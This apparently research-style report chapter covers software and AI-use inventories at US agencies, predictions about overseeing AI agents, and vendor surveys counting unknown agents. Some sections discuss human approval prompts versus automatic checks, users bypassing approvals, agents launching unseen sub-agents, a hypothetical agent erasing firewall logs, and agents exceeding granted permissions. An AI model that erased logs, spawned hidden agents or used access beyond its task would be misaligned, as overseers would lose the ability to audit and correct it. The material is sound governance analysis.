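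Those tokens still served their purpose, but the customers had little control over how safely another company stored them. The stolen data also contained older credentials. Cloudflare, an internet services company, reported in *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (2025) that it had found 104 of its own access tokens in the Salesforce data the hackers copied from it. The data came from customer support cases, where people paste in whatever might help solve a problem. Cloudflare saw no suspicious activity linked to the 104 tokens but replaced them all. An inventory of approved applications would have included Drift, but not a token that someone had pasted into a support case and forgotten.

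## US government inventories of software and AI, 2014 to 2026

US agencies drew up their Year 2000 inventories for a single emergency, but in 2016 Congress told them to keep a permanent list of the software they paid for. The next year, a House committee began publicly grading 24 major agencies on their lists. GAO had reviewed the same 24 agencies before the law, and it reviewed nine of them again after the grading stopped. These reviews are the closest thing we have to a before-and-after test of compulsory inventories, although GAO did not test the same thing each time.

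### From two inventories to 24

A software licence sets out who may use a program, and often how many people or computers it covers. Agencies waste money if they buy too many licences and may owe the vendor extra fees if they buy too few. GAO's *Federal Software Licenses* (2014) found that two of 24 federal agencies had a comprehensive inventory of their licences, 20 had a partial one and two had none. It also found that no agency fully tracked and maintained its inventory.

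GAO wanted the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to order agencies to fix this. OMB disagreed that an order was necessary but issued one in June 2016. In July, the MEGABYTE Act of 2016 made the requirement law. Each agency's chief information officer had to use automated tools to build an inventory covering 80% of the agency's spending on licences, and report the savings every year for six years. OMB had to publish the reports.

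Because the target is a share of spending, an agency could meet it without listing free software or anything its own staff had written, such as the buyer's spreadsheet of delivery dates.

The grades in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *COR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2020) show how quickly agencies improved. The committee gave an agency a C for having a comprehensive, regularly updated inventory and an A for also using it to make spending decisions.

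| Grading | A | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| November 2017 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| May 2018 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| December 2018 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| June 2019 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| December 2019 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| July 2020 | 23 | 0 | 1 |

The last agency to pass was the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce. A contractor who had assessed OPM's licences told FedScoop that staff there kept saying they lacked people and money (*Agencies slow to comply with MEGABYTE as deadline nears*, 2017). All 24 agencies had inventories by December 2020, according to GAO's testimony to Congress (Harris, *Information Technology*, 2022), and the committee dropped the category. Tony Scott, a former federal chief information officer, had told MeriTalk that he would rather keep it.

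Agencies reported saving about $2.1 billion through better licence management after 2014, a figure that GAO repeats. Some of these savings might have happened anyway. In 2012, before any of these rules, one agency reported saving about $181 million by combining its licence agreements, even though GAO described the agency's oversight as ad hoc.

### What GAO tested in 2024

GAO's *Federal Software Licenses* (2024) examined the five most widely used sets of licences at each of nine agencies. It checked whether the agency tracked how many licences it was using, and whether it regularly compared that number with the number it had bought. No agency fully did either. Six partly tracked their use, and five partly made the comparison. The Departments of Agriculture, Housing and Urban Development, and Veterans Affairs did neither, even partly.

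Carol Harris, the GAO director responsible for the review, said in an interview for Federal News Network's *Expensive software licenses still snare too many agencies* that all 24 agencies had inventories by 2020 but none of the nine still had one, which she called "a real backslide". Her report doesn't quite support that, because an agency could have an inventory and still fail the 2024 test. For example, an agency might correctly list 10,000 licences for a design program, with the price and renewal date, but fail because it doesn't know that only 3,000 people ever open the program. Several of the nine agencies could show GAO how many licences they had bought, but not how many they were using.

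The 2024 test is more comparable to the other result from 2014, that no agency fully tracked and maintained its inventory. No agency passed either time, although GAO had accepted in between that agencies were doing the work. In October 2017, Agriculture showed GAO that a new tool could record when staff last used a program on each of almost 6,500 computers. GAO closed its recommendation on tracking, and the committee raised the department's grade from F to A the next month. Six years later, Agriculture could not document that it tracked the use of any of its five most widely used sets of licences.

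The department may have let the work lapse, or the 2017 demonstration may have covered only a small part of the department, since in 2022 it reported more than 120,000 licences for Salesforce products alone. The committee based its grades on GAO's record of which 2014 recommendations agencies had carried out, so an agency could earn an A by satisfying GAO once. The perfect score in 2020 therefore probably overstated how well agencies knew their software, and some of the later decline may only reflect a stricter test.

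The Social Security Administration checked its own use of Microsoft's server software before renewing, and found that accepting Microsoft's count would have cost it an extra $8.8 million. But six of the nine agencies had no procedures for this kind of check, and the other three didn't follow theirs consistently. In early 2026, GAO still listed all 18 of its recommendations as open, six of them partly addressed.

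### How much the grading explains

The timing suggests that grading helped. Only three agencies had a passing grade almost a year after the law passed, but 18 had an A eighteen months after the first grades. However, agencies needed time to buy and install inventory tools whatever Congress did, and OMB's order and GAO's follow-up also pushed them to improve. Without a comparison group, we can't say how much each contributed. The law covered every executive agency, but the committee graded only 24. Comparing these with ungraded agencies might have separated the effect of the grades from that of the law, but GAO's reviews did not include any ungraded agencies.

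The evidence that agencies' lists got worse is weaker than the evidence that they improved. GAO's October 2023 ratings came after the committee had stopped grading licences and the six years of compulsory savings reports had ended. Agencies may have neglected their lists once nobody was checking, but the ratings would have been the same if agencies had never done the work properly.

### Lists of AI uses

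An executive order in December 2020 required agencies to publish inventories of their AI, and Congress put the requirement into law two years later. These inventories list "use cases", the specific purposes for which an agency uses or plans to use AI, such as answering taxpayers' questions.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found about 1,200 use cases in the inventories of 20 agencies, only about 200 of them in operation. Five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use they reported, though they may have left other uses out. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two of them had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

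The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory until March 2026, two months after that year's deadline, although it had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021. It had an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024 but never released it, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* (2026). Officials blamed poor documentation, staff turnover and a belief that they had no AI systems to report, Hansen (2026) writes in MeriTalk.

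The same agency had earned an A for its software licences at every grading from December 2018, so it could evidently keep a list when a committee graded it. The committee's scorecard still had no category for AI at the end of 2021. This suggests that grading may matter, but licences are also easier to list because each purchase leaves an invoice. Listing AI requires someone to recognise that a fraud-detection tool, for example, counts as AI.

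The federal AI inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (Government Executive, 2026) puts the increase at 105%, from 1,757 in 2024. *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (CDO Magazine, 2026) gives the 2024 total as 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, which would make the increase 69%. The lower total is probably an earlier count, since *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025) reported just over 1,700 uses when 37 agencies had published their inventories. Part of the growth comes from the rise in reporting agencies, from 41 to 56. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (Global Government Forum, 2026).

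Reported AI use has grown quickly even among agencies that were already reporting it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 11 agencies reported 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024.

### The tax agency's inventory

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines one inventory much more closely, that of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS reported 10 AI uses in August 2022 and had 126 active uses in its internal inventory by June 2025. Some of that growth came from uses discovered late. The IRS had started 43 uses before August 2022 that did not appear in its inventory until 2023 or later. It also began work in November 2022 on a tool to spot employees who might misuse its systems, but did not add the tool to the inventory until June 2025.

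GAO found at least one problem with the information in 62 entries. More than a quarter of all entries did not state the expected benefit, and almost a tenth did not give the status or stage of development. The criminal investigation unit had not listed several tools that gathered online information for its cases, partly because its officials found OMB's rules on commercial tools unclear. The IRS had also left out AI used by ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, and the officials responsible said they hadn't known the company was using AI. About 80% of the listed uses involved contractors to some degree, but as of May 2025 the procurement office had not searched its existing contracts for other uses of AI.

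A better list would have helped the IRS itself. Two units had each built a tool to find possible audit issues on the same tax form. Officials in one unit said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other tool sooner.

The IRS case is also the best evidence here that inventories get worse when checking weakens, because GAO could ask the people who did the checking. In 2024 a central team reviewed every entry for quality, and staff made sure that important fields were complete as OMB's deadline approached. In early 2025 the team lost more than three-quarters of its staff and suspended its reviews. It began accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, reasoning that a partial entry was better than none, which was probably right in the circumstances. OMB still required an inventory, so it is hard to blame a lack of outside pressure,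 but the case shows that an annual deadline doesn't keep an inventory accurate if nobody has time to check it.

Publication hasn't been enough either. The Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, has published AI inventories every year since 2022, and GAO still found these problems. The licence inventories improved when GAO judged whether each agency had done the work and the committee published a grade for each one. I cautiously conclude that agencies complete a list when an outsider both checks it and publishes the result, and that they complete the parts the outsider checks.

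### What an entry records about an agent

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out every field in the inventory. The fields cover some of the information an organisation would need to oversee an agent.

| Question | What the inventory records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | The name, purpose and stage of each use | How many agents serve that purpose |
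| Who is responsible? | A contact email address | A named owner |
| What may it do? | Its outputs, and whether it involves personal data | Its accounts, its permissions and the records it can change |
| How can someone stop it? | Whether a deployed high-impact use has a fail-safe | Who can stop it, and how |

Suppose the finance analyst with the refund agent worked for a federal agency and reported the agent properly. In her inventory entry, she would write that it speeds up refunds, list approved refunds as its output, and name Microsoft as the vendor. No field covers whether the agent runs on her login or could change a customer's bank details. The public version could replace her email address with one for general inquiries.

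One field is for the system's security authorisation, which a reader might be able to trace to a security plan listing the agent's accounts. At GSA, though, many of those plans did not list the accounts that bots used.

Some agents might not get their own inventory entry. OMB lets agencies report 20 common commercial uses collectively, unless a use is high-impact, because listing every instance would be impractical. This makes sense for software that drafts a memo, but the 20 uses also include booking travel accommodation, managing social media posts and managing security controls. An agent doing these tasks could spend money, make public statements for the agency or change who can access its systems.

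Even a single inventory entry can cover several uses. The IRS had one entry for a tool it first built to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units now use the tool to select returns for enforcement. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks differ, but the IRS disagreed because all three uses have a similar goal. Using a single entry would hide more for an agent, since two copies with the same goal can have very different permissions.

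An entry can also create work for the agency that files it. By April 2026 agencies had to apply minimum risk management practices to their high-impact AI uses or end those uses. FedScoop (2026) reported that several agencies altered their inventories around that time and that some removed the high-impact label. They may have been correcting mistakes, but removing the label also removes the obligation, and agencies do not have to explain the change in the inventory.

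## What the record predicts for AI agents, and where the comparison may fail

Organisations as different as Knight Capital and the IRS lost track of software for the same few reasons. If those reasons also apply to AI agents, we should expect five things to happen. Each prediction could be wrong, and the table lists the evidence that would show it.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
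| 1. Central lists will miss a large share of running agents | Independent searches of ordinary companies find fewer than one in ten agents missing from the list |
| 2. Permissions will outlast the task and the person who granted them | Audits find that most agents lose their access within a month of finishing their task or losing their owner |
| 3. Full records will appear mainly where an outsider demands them, and decay when the demand weakens | Companies that no outsider checks keep records as complete as companies that regulators check, or records stay complete for years after the checks stop |
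| 4. Bans will hide use more than end it | After a ban, more of the earlier users stop than carry on out of sight |
| 5. Controls that the system enforces will hold better than those that rely on people to fill in forms or read logs | Human reviewers catch as many dangerous actions as automatic checks do |

The cut-offs of one in ten and one month are judgements, because the record doesn't supply natural ones.

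### Missing agents and leftover permissions

The prediction that central lists of agents will be incomplete has the most historical support. The IRS and the Defense Logistics Agency both left many systems out of their inventories, despite having good reason to complete them. Teams can get software faster than a central office can notice it, and someone who builds a small tool rarely thinks of it as a system that belongs on a list. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) describes companies using simple development tools to add agents faster than they add the staff and procedures to govern them. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they report the worries of governance professionals, not a count of agents.

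Trading firms are the main exception in the record, since most of those the FCA examined in 2025 had complete inventories of their algorithms. A firm might therefore have a complete list of its trading agents but not of the agents in its accounts office.

Leftover permissions pile up, as old SSH keys do, because removing one might break something and leaving it seems harmless. Sometimes, as with GSA's retired bots, nobody has planned for removal. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, 2026) already lists permissions that outlast their original use among the problems of agents in health systems, though it tests its proposed remedy only in a simulation.

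Companies had not solved the problem of excess permissions before agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing code, had more permissions than they needed. According to the paper, excess permissions persist because the people and programs that hold them mostly never use them. A clerk may go years without noticing that she can still approve payments. Agents are less predictable in this respect, because they often choose a tool with more permissions when one with fewer would do.

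*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems, plus five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted, but few of the research systems did. The prediction is that people will forget to revoke permissions even when the software lets them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expiry timers for authority that one agent passes to another. If companies put timers on all their agents' permissions, the prediction could easily fail, because forgotten permissions would expire on their own.

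### Outside checks and bans

The team that keeps good records does the work, while most of the benefit goes to auditors, security staff or whoever takes over the job. Section 404 and the House committee's grades gave managers their own reason to keep them. But the IRS's entries got worse while OMB still required them, so an outside requirement is not enough by itself.

US banks offer a way to test this prediction. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued joint guidance on model risk. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, according to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), although banks remain responsible for governing systems the guidance does not cover. If outside demand matters as much as the record suggests, banks can be expected to keep fuller records of the models the guidance covers than of their agents. Banks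 have also had longer to document their older models, so a fair comparison would use models and agents of about the same age.

The prediction about bans has the weakest support. It draws mainly on the review by Klotz and colleagues and on the savings bank whose clean-ups did not last. The mechanism is plausible, since people still have to do the work after a ban removes the tool.

Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, model employees who use personal chatbot accounts at work, and conclude that a ban leaves risk nearly unchanged. This offers little numerical support for the prediction, because the result follows almost by definition from how the model scores companies. It counts how many of seven kinds of technical control a company has, such as software that blocks confidential text from leaving a laptop, and risk falls as the score rises. A company that only issues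 a ban scores zero, so its risk cannot fall. Bello and Hastings acknowledge that the model is not empirical. They also draw on earlier research to argue that a ban without a usable alternative leads employees to hide experiments they would otherwise have run openly, which is closer to the prediction.

Agents may be easier to ban than chatbots. The finance analyst can paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot on her own phone without anyone at work knowing, but her refund agent needs access to the ERP system, which an administrator can refuse. A ban enforced this way might end the use, so the prediction is most likely to hold for bans with no technical enforcement.

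### Automatic checks and tired reviewers

Controls that relied on people reading emails or logs failed at Knight Capital and GSA, while the trading firms that the FCA examined did better with automatic limits on orders. Automatic limits apply equally to every transaction, whereas people usually stop paying attention after reviewing many harmless ones.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project, and researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

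Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the automatic check the default in its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and people might be more careful with their employer's database. But ordinary users behave much the same way, approving 97% of requests. Most of those requests were presumably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work, so people may review quite well when they face a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

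Automatic checks can fail too. The one in this experiment is an AI model, and it missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. A fixed rule such as "no refund over $500" would not miss a refund above its limit. But people can break automatic checks by accident, as Knight's programmers did with an automatic counter. Users can also switch off some controls, and 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed its requests for approval or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

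### Agents choose their own steps

The five predictions are based mostly on the history of software that followed fixed instructions. Some older oversight methods work much less well when an agent chooses its own steps.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to prepare a quarterly report. It might read the customer database, open the financial records, look up competitors on the web and email the result. If an agent can use any of ten tools at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences, and nobody can review them all beforehand.

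Some of those sequences will be harmful even though every step is allowed. An agent may have good reasons to read salary data and to email contractors, but it should not email the salaries to the contractors. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses this kind of risk, and that an agent's reach also depends on the other agents it can influence. The ERP check for clashing pairs of functions deals with a simpler version of the problem, but it doesn't cover the mailbox, and an agent can easily combine an action there with one in the ERP system.

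*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* also warns that a restriction can push an agent towards a route nobody anticipated. Automatic limits are therefore likely to work best at the point where the damage would occur. For example, a cap on outgoing payments works whichever route the agent took.

Testing an agent is also less reliable than testing a fixed ERP rule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently on two identical requests, so an agent that handled an invoice correctly in March might handle the same invoice wrongly in April, even if its settings haven't changed.

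Many agents also act under someone else's name. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of surveyed organisations could not clearly distinguish their agents' actions from people's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that 43% used shared or generic accounts for agents, 31% let agents run under a person's identity, and 36% gave agents their own identity, with more than one answer allowed. Aembit, which sells access controls for software, commissioned the survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Some of GSA's bots also used a person's login, but their fixed rules would have helped an investigator identify their actions. With an agent, the only evidence may be a log that records its actions under the wrong name.

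### What agents could make easier

Other differences work in the organisation's favour, and they could make the predictions too pessimistic.

Spreadsheets keep no audit trail, but an agent can record every tool it uses and every result it gets. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents and found that ten provided detailed records of the agent's actions. Twelve either offered no monitoring of use or only told users when they had reached a limit, and four had no documented way to stop the agent. Some may have had features that their makers did not describe publicly, and products have changed since the index closed at the end of 2025.

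A full log may still be hard to use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely organised. In their hypothetical example, an agent that installs security updates has permission to change almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. A company that relies on logs should keep them where the agent cannot alter them.

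Agents could also do some of the paperwork and searching that people neglect. In *AI Trust OS*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which an agent reads the technical records that AI applications produce and registers any application missing from the inventory. A language model then writes compliance documents from the results of automatic checks. This would help with the first and third predictions, because it removes much of the work that made people leave lists incomplete. But the agent reads records from only two monitoring products, so it cannot find an application that sends nothing to either. The analyst who built the refund agent in an afternoon would probably not have connected it to a monitoring product.

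Permissions could become much narrower. Companies give people permissions by role because nobody has time to change them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and issue only the permissions the task needs, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues. For example, software could let the refund agent refund one order, up to the price of that order, for ten minutes. Even a very capable agent cannot misuse a credential it never had. If this became normal practice, the prediction about leftover permissions would probably be wrong. Task-based permissions would work less well for an instruction such as "pay valid invoices promptly and query anything odd", which doesn't specify which invoices or accounts the agent will need.

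Finally, most agents depend on a few suppliers. Almost all of the 30 in the index ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company could look for agents by watching for connections to those suppliers, a method that could never find spreadsheets. But Canale and Soulis describe several ways around this. Some services resell many suppliers' models through a single connection, private relays can have any address, and a model that runs on the user's own computer needs no outside connection. A user can often switch between these routes by changing one setting.

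A few suppliers can also change the controls at many companies at once. When Anthropic made its automatic check the default in August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans used it unless someone had chosen otherwise. A supplier could weaken a default just as quickly. No spreadsheet vendor had comparable influence over how people checked their formulas.

### Agents that build more tools

Unlike spreadsheets, which did not create other spreadsheets, AI agents can set up other agents, write scripts and schedule jobs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the people running an agent may not always see the sub-agents it starts.

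*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the closest thing to a measurement. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied public MCP servers, small programs that give an agent access to a tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol standard. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Over a similar period, tools that change things, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use, which Stein estimated from downloads. So agents help build tools for other agents, and the tools agents use increasingly make changes. But people may have requested every one of those servers, and the study covers only published ones.

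Canale and Soulis use a simple model to work out what would happen if agents built tools without anyone asking. It tracks the stock of unapproved tools in a company from month to month:

next month's stock = (1 − d + s·f) × this month's stock + new tools made by agent users

Here d is the share of tools the company retires each month, f is the share of tools that are agents, and s is the number of new tools each agent creates per month without a person's involvement.

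Suppose a company has 1,000 unapproved tools, of which 200 are agents, so f is 0.2. Each agent creates a new tool every two months, so s is 0.5 and s·f is 0.10. The agents add 100 tools this month. If the company retires 5% of its tools, it removes 50, and the total grows to 1,050. At this net growth rate of 5% a month, the total doubles in about 14 months, not counting anything that employees build with their agents.

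If the company retires 15% instead, it removes 150 tools while the agents add 100, so the existing stock shrinks by 5% a month. The stock stops changing when this loss equals the number of new tools that employees make. Canale and Soulis assume that each agent user makes half a tool a month and that eventually everyone uses agents. The stock therefore settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or ten tools per employee, which is ten times the level in their version without agents.

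Near the threshold, a small change in the retirement rate makes a large difference. The stock settles at 50 tools per employee when the rate is 11%, but never settles when it is 9%.

All these values are illustrative. Nobody has measured s, and Canale and Soulis do not claim that any company is above the threshold. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out obvious limits, such as computing budgets and the number of useful tasks. Treating f as constant is another weakness. If agents mostly create ordinary scripts, which create nothing further, the share of agents falls as the stock grows, and growth slows or stops.

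However, the model may overestimate retirement. It counts a tool as retired when people abandon it, which makes sense for a spreadsheet because it does nothing unless someone opens it. But a forgotten refund agent keeps paying refunds, so for agents like this, d should include only those that have stopped.

The prediction that lists will miss many agents doesn't depend on s. If agents never built anything on their own, s would be zero, but a company that retired 5% of its tools each month would still end up with 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or ten tools per employee. All of that growth would come from employees who find it easy to build things. To learn whether agents also add to it, a company could sample its unapproved tools and trace each one to the request that created it. The tools with no human request behind them would give the first real estimate of s.

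## Counting agents, 2025 and 2026: surveys, scans and a detection experiment

The first prediction is that central lists miss a large share of running agents. The best test would be an independent search of ordinary companies, but nobody seems to have published one. The available evidence consists of surveys, scans that security vendors ran on their customers' computers, and a small experiment on how well software can find agents.

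### What security staff have found

The most direct survey evidence comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security. In January 2026 it surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online. Of these, 68% claimed high visibility into their organisation's agents, but 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Since 68% and 82% add up to 150%, at least half must have given both answers. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

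These answers may reflect careful searching rather than overconfidence. A company that searches carefully will find forgotten agents and may then have good reason to think few are left, while a company that never looks will have none to report. The press release's headline, that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, therefore overstates the result, because companies already know about the agents they have found.

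The definition was also loose. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), the 82% had discovered an "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT staff did not know about. These turned up most often in internal automation and scripting, so some may have been ordinary scripts, which companies were losing track of long before agents existed.

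The biggest problem is that the figure counts companies, not agents. A company that runs 500 agents and found one it didn't recognise counts the same as one that runs ten and had listed only two. The prediction would fail if fewer than one agent in ten were missing from companies' lists, and the survey can't show whether the typical company's share is higher or lower than that.

The Cloud Security Alliance did ask 445 professionals for a number in a late 2025 survey paid for by Zenity, another agent-security vendor. In the resulting report, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, for the vendor Strata Identity, 58% estimated they had between 1 and 100 agents altogether. These bands are too wide to be much use, because a company with 2 unsanctioned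 agents out of 90 would give the same answers as a company with 90 out of 100. Respondents could also count only the unsanctioned agents they knew about.

The surveys are more informative about the other oversight questions. Only 15% of the Zenity respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. In the January survey, 68% reviewed their agents' permissions but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). This gap, which GSA also had with its office bots, fits the second prediction, that permissions will outlast the task.

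### How the question changes the answer

Managers become less confident as the questions get more specific. Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published in October, that included both broad and narrow questions about visibility. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* includes a broad question put to executives in March, and its *Global CISO Insights 2026* includes narrower ones put to heads of security. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026) reports a May survey by Pathlock, which sells access controls.

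| Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 292 executives (Okta) | Are you confident in your visibility into AI tools? | 90% yes |
| 1,100 decision-makers (Zorz) | Can you see how AI systems access data and systems? | 84% yes |
| 418 professionals (Cloud Security Alliance) | Do you have high visibility into agents? | 68% yes |
| 1,100 decision-makers (Zorz) | Can you see and audit every action an agent takes? | 49% yes |
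| 286 decision-makers (SecureWorld) | Are you confident that you know all your agents? | 51% no |
| Over 300 security chiefs (Okta) | Do you know where your agents are and what they can access? | Fewer than half confidently yes |

The questions are shortened here, and different groups answered them, so some of the decline may reflect security staff being more cautious than other executives. But the same 1,100 decision-makers answered both a broad question and a narrow one, and their figure was 35 points lower on the narrow one. "Visibility" probably means a general sense of what agents are doing, which is little help to an investigator who needs to know what one agent did on a particular day.

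In the same survey, 70% said their AI could now decide and act on matters that had needed a person's sign-off a year earlier. This figure covers AI in general and any kind of decision, so a company that lets software close duplicate support tickets counts the same as one that lets an agent pay suppliers. Still, if 70% have given up some approvals and 51% cannot audit every action, at least 21% must be in both groups. Zorz also cites an executive at Illumio, a security company, who says that organisations plan to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand it better but rarely get to that point.

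The word "agent" also makes survey results hard to interpret. In an Okta survey, 92% of executives reported widespread or moderate use of autonomous systems that act without human intervention. But Okta gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples, and many people use those products only to draft text or suggest code. *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) distinguishes between a language model that answers questions, a vendor's agent product, and an agent that a company builds itself. Each creates quite different oversight problems for companies, and when a survey combines them, we can't tell which one respondents had in mind.

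A tracking survey by the accountancy firm KPMG, which Vishnyakova cites, shows how unstable the counts can be. Among about 130 US executives, the share whose companies had deployed agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, then fell to 26% in the fourth. Chance alone would rarely produce a 16-point fall in samples of that size. Vishnyakova attributes the fall to companies moving from pilots to more demanding production systems. Executives may also have become stricter about what they called a deployment.

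### What employees and regulators report

Okta also asked 492 office workers whether they had ever used an AI tool for work "WITHOUT explicit approval" from IT or security staff. Of these workers, 52% had, and 24% did so regularly. All of them had used AI at work in the previous three months, so the share among all employees is probably lower. The workers and executives were separate groups, so the answers don't show that any executive was wrong about their own staff.

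Only 6% of the workers who used unapproved AI blamed a lack of awareness, whereas an older study of shadow IT found that most employees who broke IT standards didn't know they were doing so. Most of the AI users said it was easier to use their own accounts (80%) or that their team considered it normal (78%), and 57% found the approval process too slow or difficult. If these answers are accurate, publicising the rules will not achieve much.

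All of these surveys come from companies with something to sell, or from a body they paid. Other evidence is scarcer and mostly about AI in general. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. KPMG sells advice on AI, but the university has no detection software to promote, and the sample is far larger than the vendors'. Much of the hidden use was presumably of chatbots. The survey supports the mechanism behind the prediction, because a list that relies on people to report their tools will be incomplete if they would rather not report them, but it does not measure how many agents are missing.

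The best official source is a letter from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025, APRA examined a group of the largest of these firms. It found that they had not yet adapted their login and access management systems for AI agents, and that staff were using AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases the firms relied on written policy or on detecting misuse afterwards, without technical restrictions to prevent it. APRA also found weaknesses in how they retired AI systems.

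These are some of the most closely supervised companies in Australia, and APRA has no sales motive to exaggerate. But its letter includes no counts. APRA tells firms to keep an inventory of AI tools and uses but doesn't report how complete their existing inventories were. The US tax agency's AI inventory is still the best example of an actual list checked by outsiders, though it lists uses of AI, not individual agents.

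### Unknown agents and actual harm

In the January survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. The published results don't show that unknown agents caused these incidents, although security vendors often present the two together as if they did. A known agent can also do serious damage if it has too much access.

The incident figures also depend on the wording. In the Zenity survey, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent. Okta asked about AI-related security issues or close calls and got 58%, while the October survey included warning signs and got three in four. The rise from 47% to 65% between the Cloud Security Alliance's two surveys could reflect a real increase over a few months, but the surveys had different sponsors and questionnaires. Oddly, every respondent with an incident in the January survey reported a material effect on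 the business, perhaps because they left out minor incidents.

Sponsors can exaggerate the results further. Zenity's chief executive called agents exceeding their permissions "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", but 53% of respondents to his company's survey had seen it happen. He seems to have counted everyone except the 8% who answered that it never happened.

IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which Canale and Soulis cite, comes closer to linking unapproved AI with harm. One in five of the breached organisations had a breach involving shadow AI, and breaches cost organisations with a lot of shadow AI $670,000 more on average. However, IBM studied only organisations that had been breached, and those that are careless about AI may also be careless about security in general.

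### Scans of developers' machines

A scan can find software that survey respondents forget to mention. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server and that 43% used two or more AI coding tools. Among developers with MCP servers, one in seven had at least one security problem in their setup, by the criteria of Snyk, which sells the scanner.

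This is good evidence that many developers have given agents extra tools, but weaker evidence about unknown agents, because an MCP server isn't an agent and may go unused after one try. Developers, some of them early adopters of the scanner, are also likely to have more of this software than an accounts clerk.

More importantly, the published results include no comparison of the servers with any company's list. Snyk warns only that servers "may be installed" outside the central inventory, but Canale and Soulis cite this as a finding that they were.

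A second claim from the same vendor, that most security teams see only about a third of their organisation's AI, has a similar weakness. Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) draws on scans of about 1.39 million code repositories from more than 3,000 customer accounts. The third is the share of AI components that are models, and the rest are datasets, MCP servers, agent frameworks and other supporting software. A company with two models and four other components would be counted as seeing a third of its AI, even if its engineers had documented all six. The scans show that a list of models would leave out most AI components, but they don't measure how many components security teams know about.

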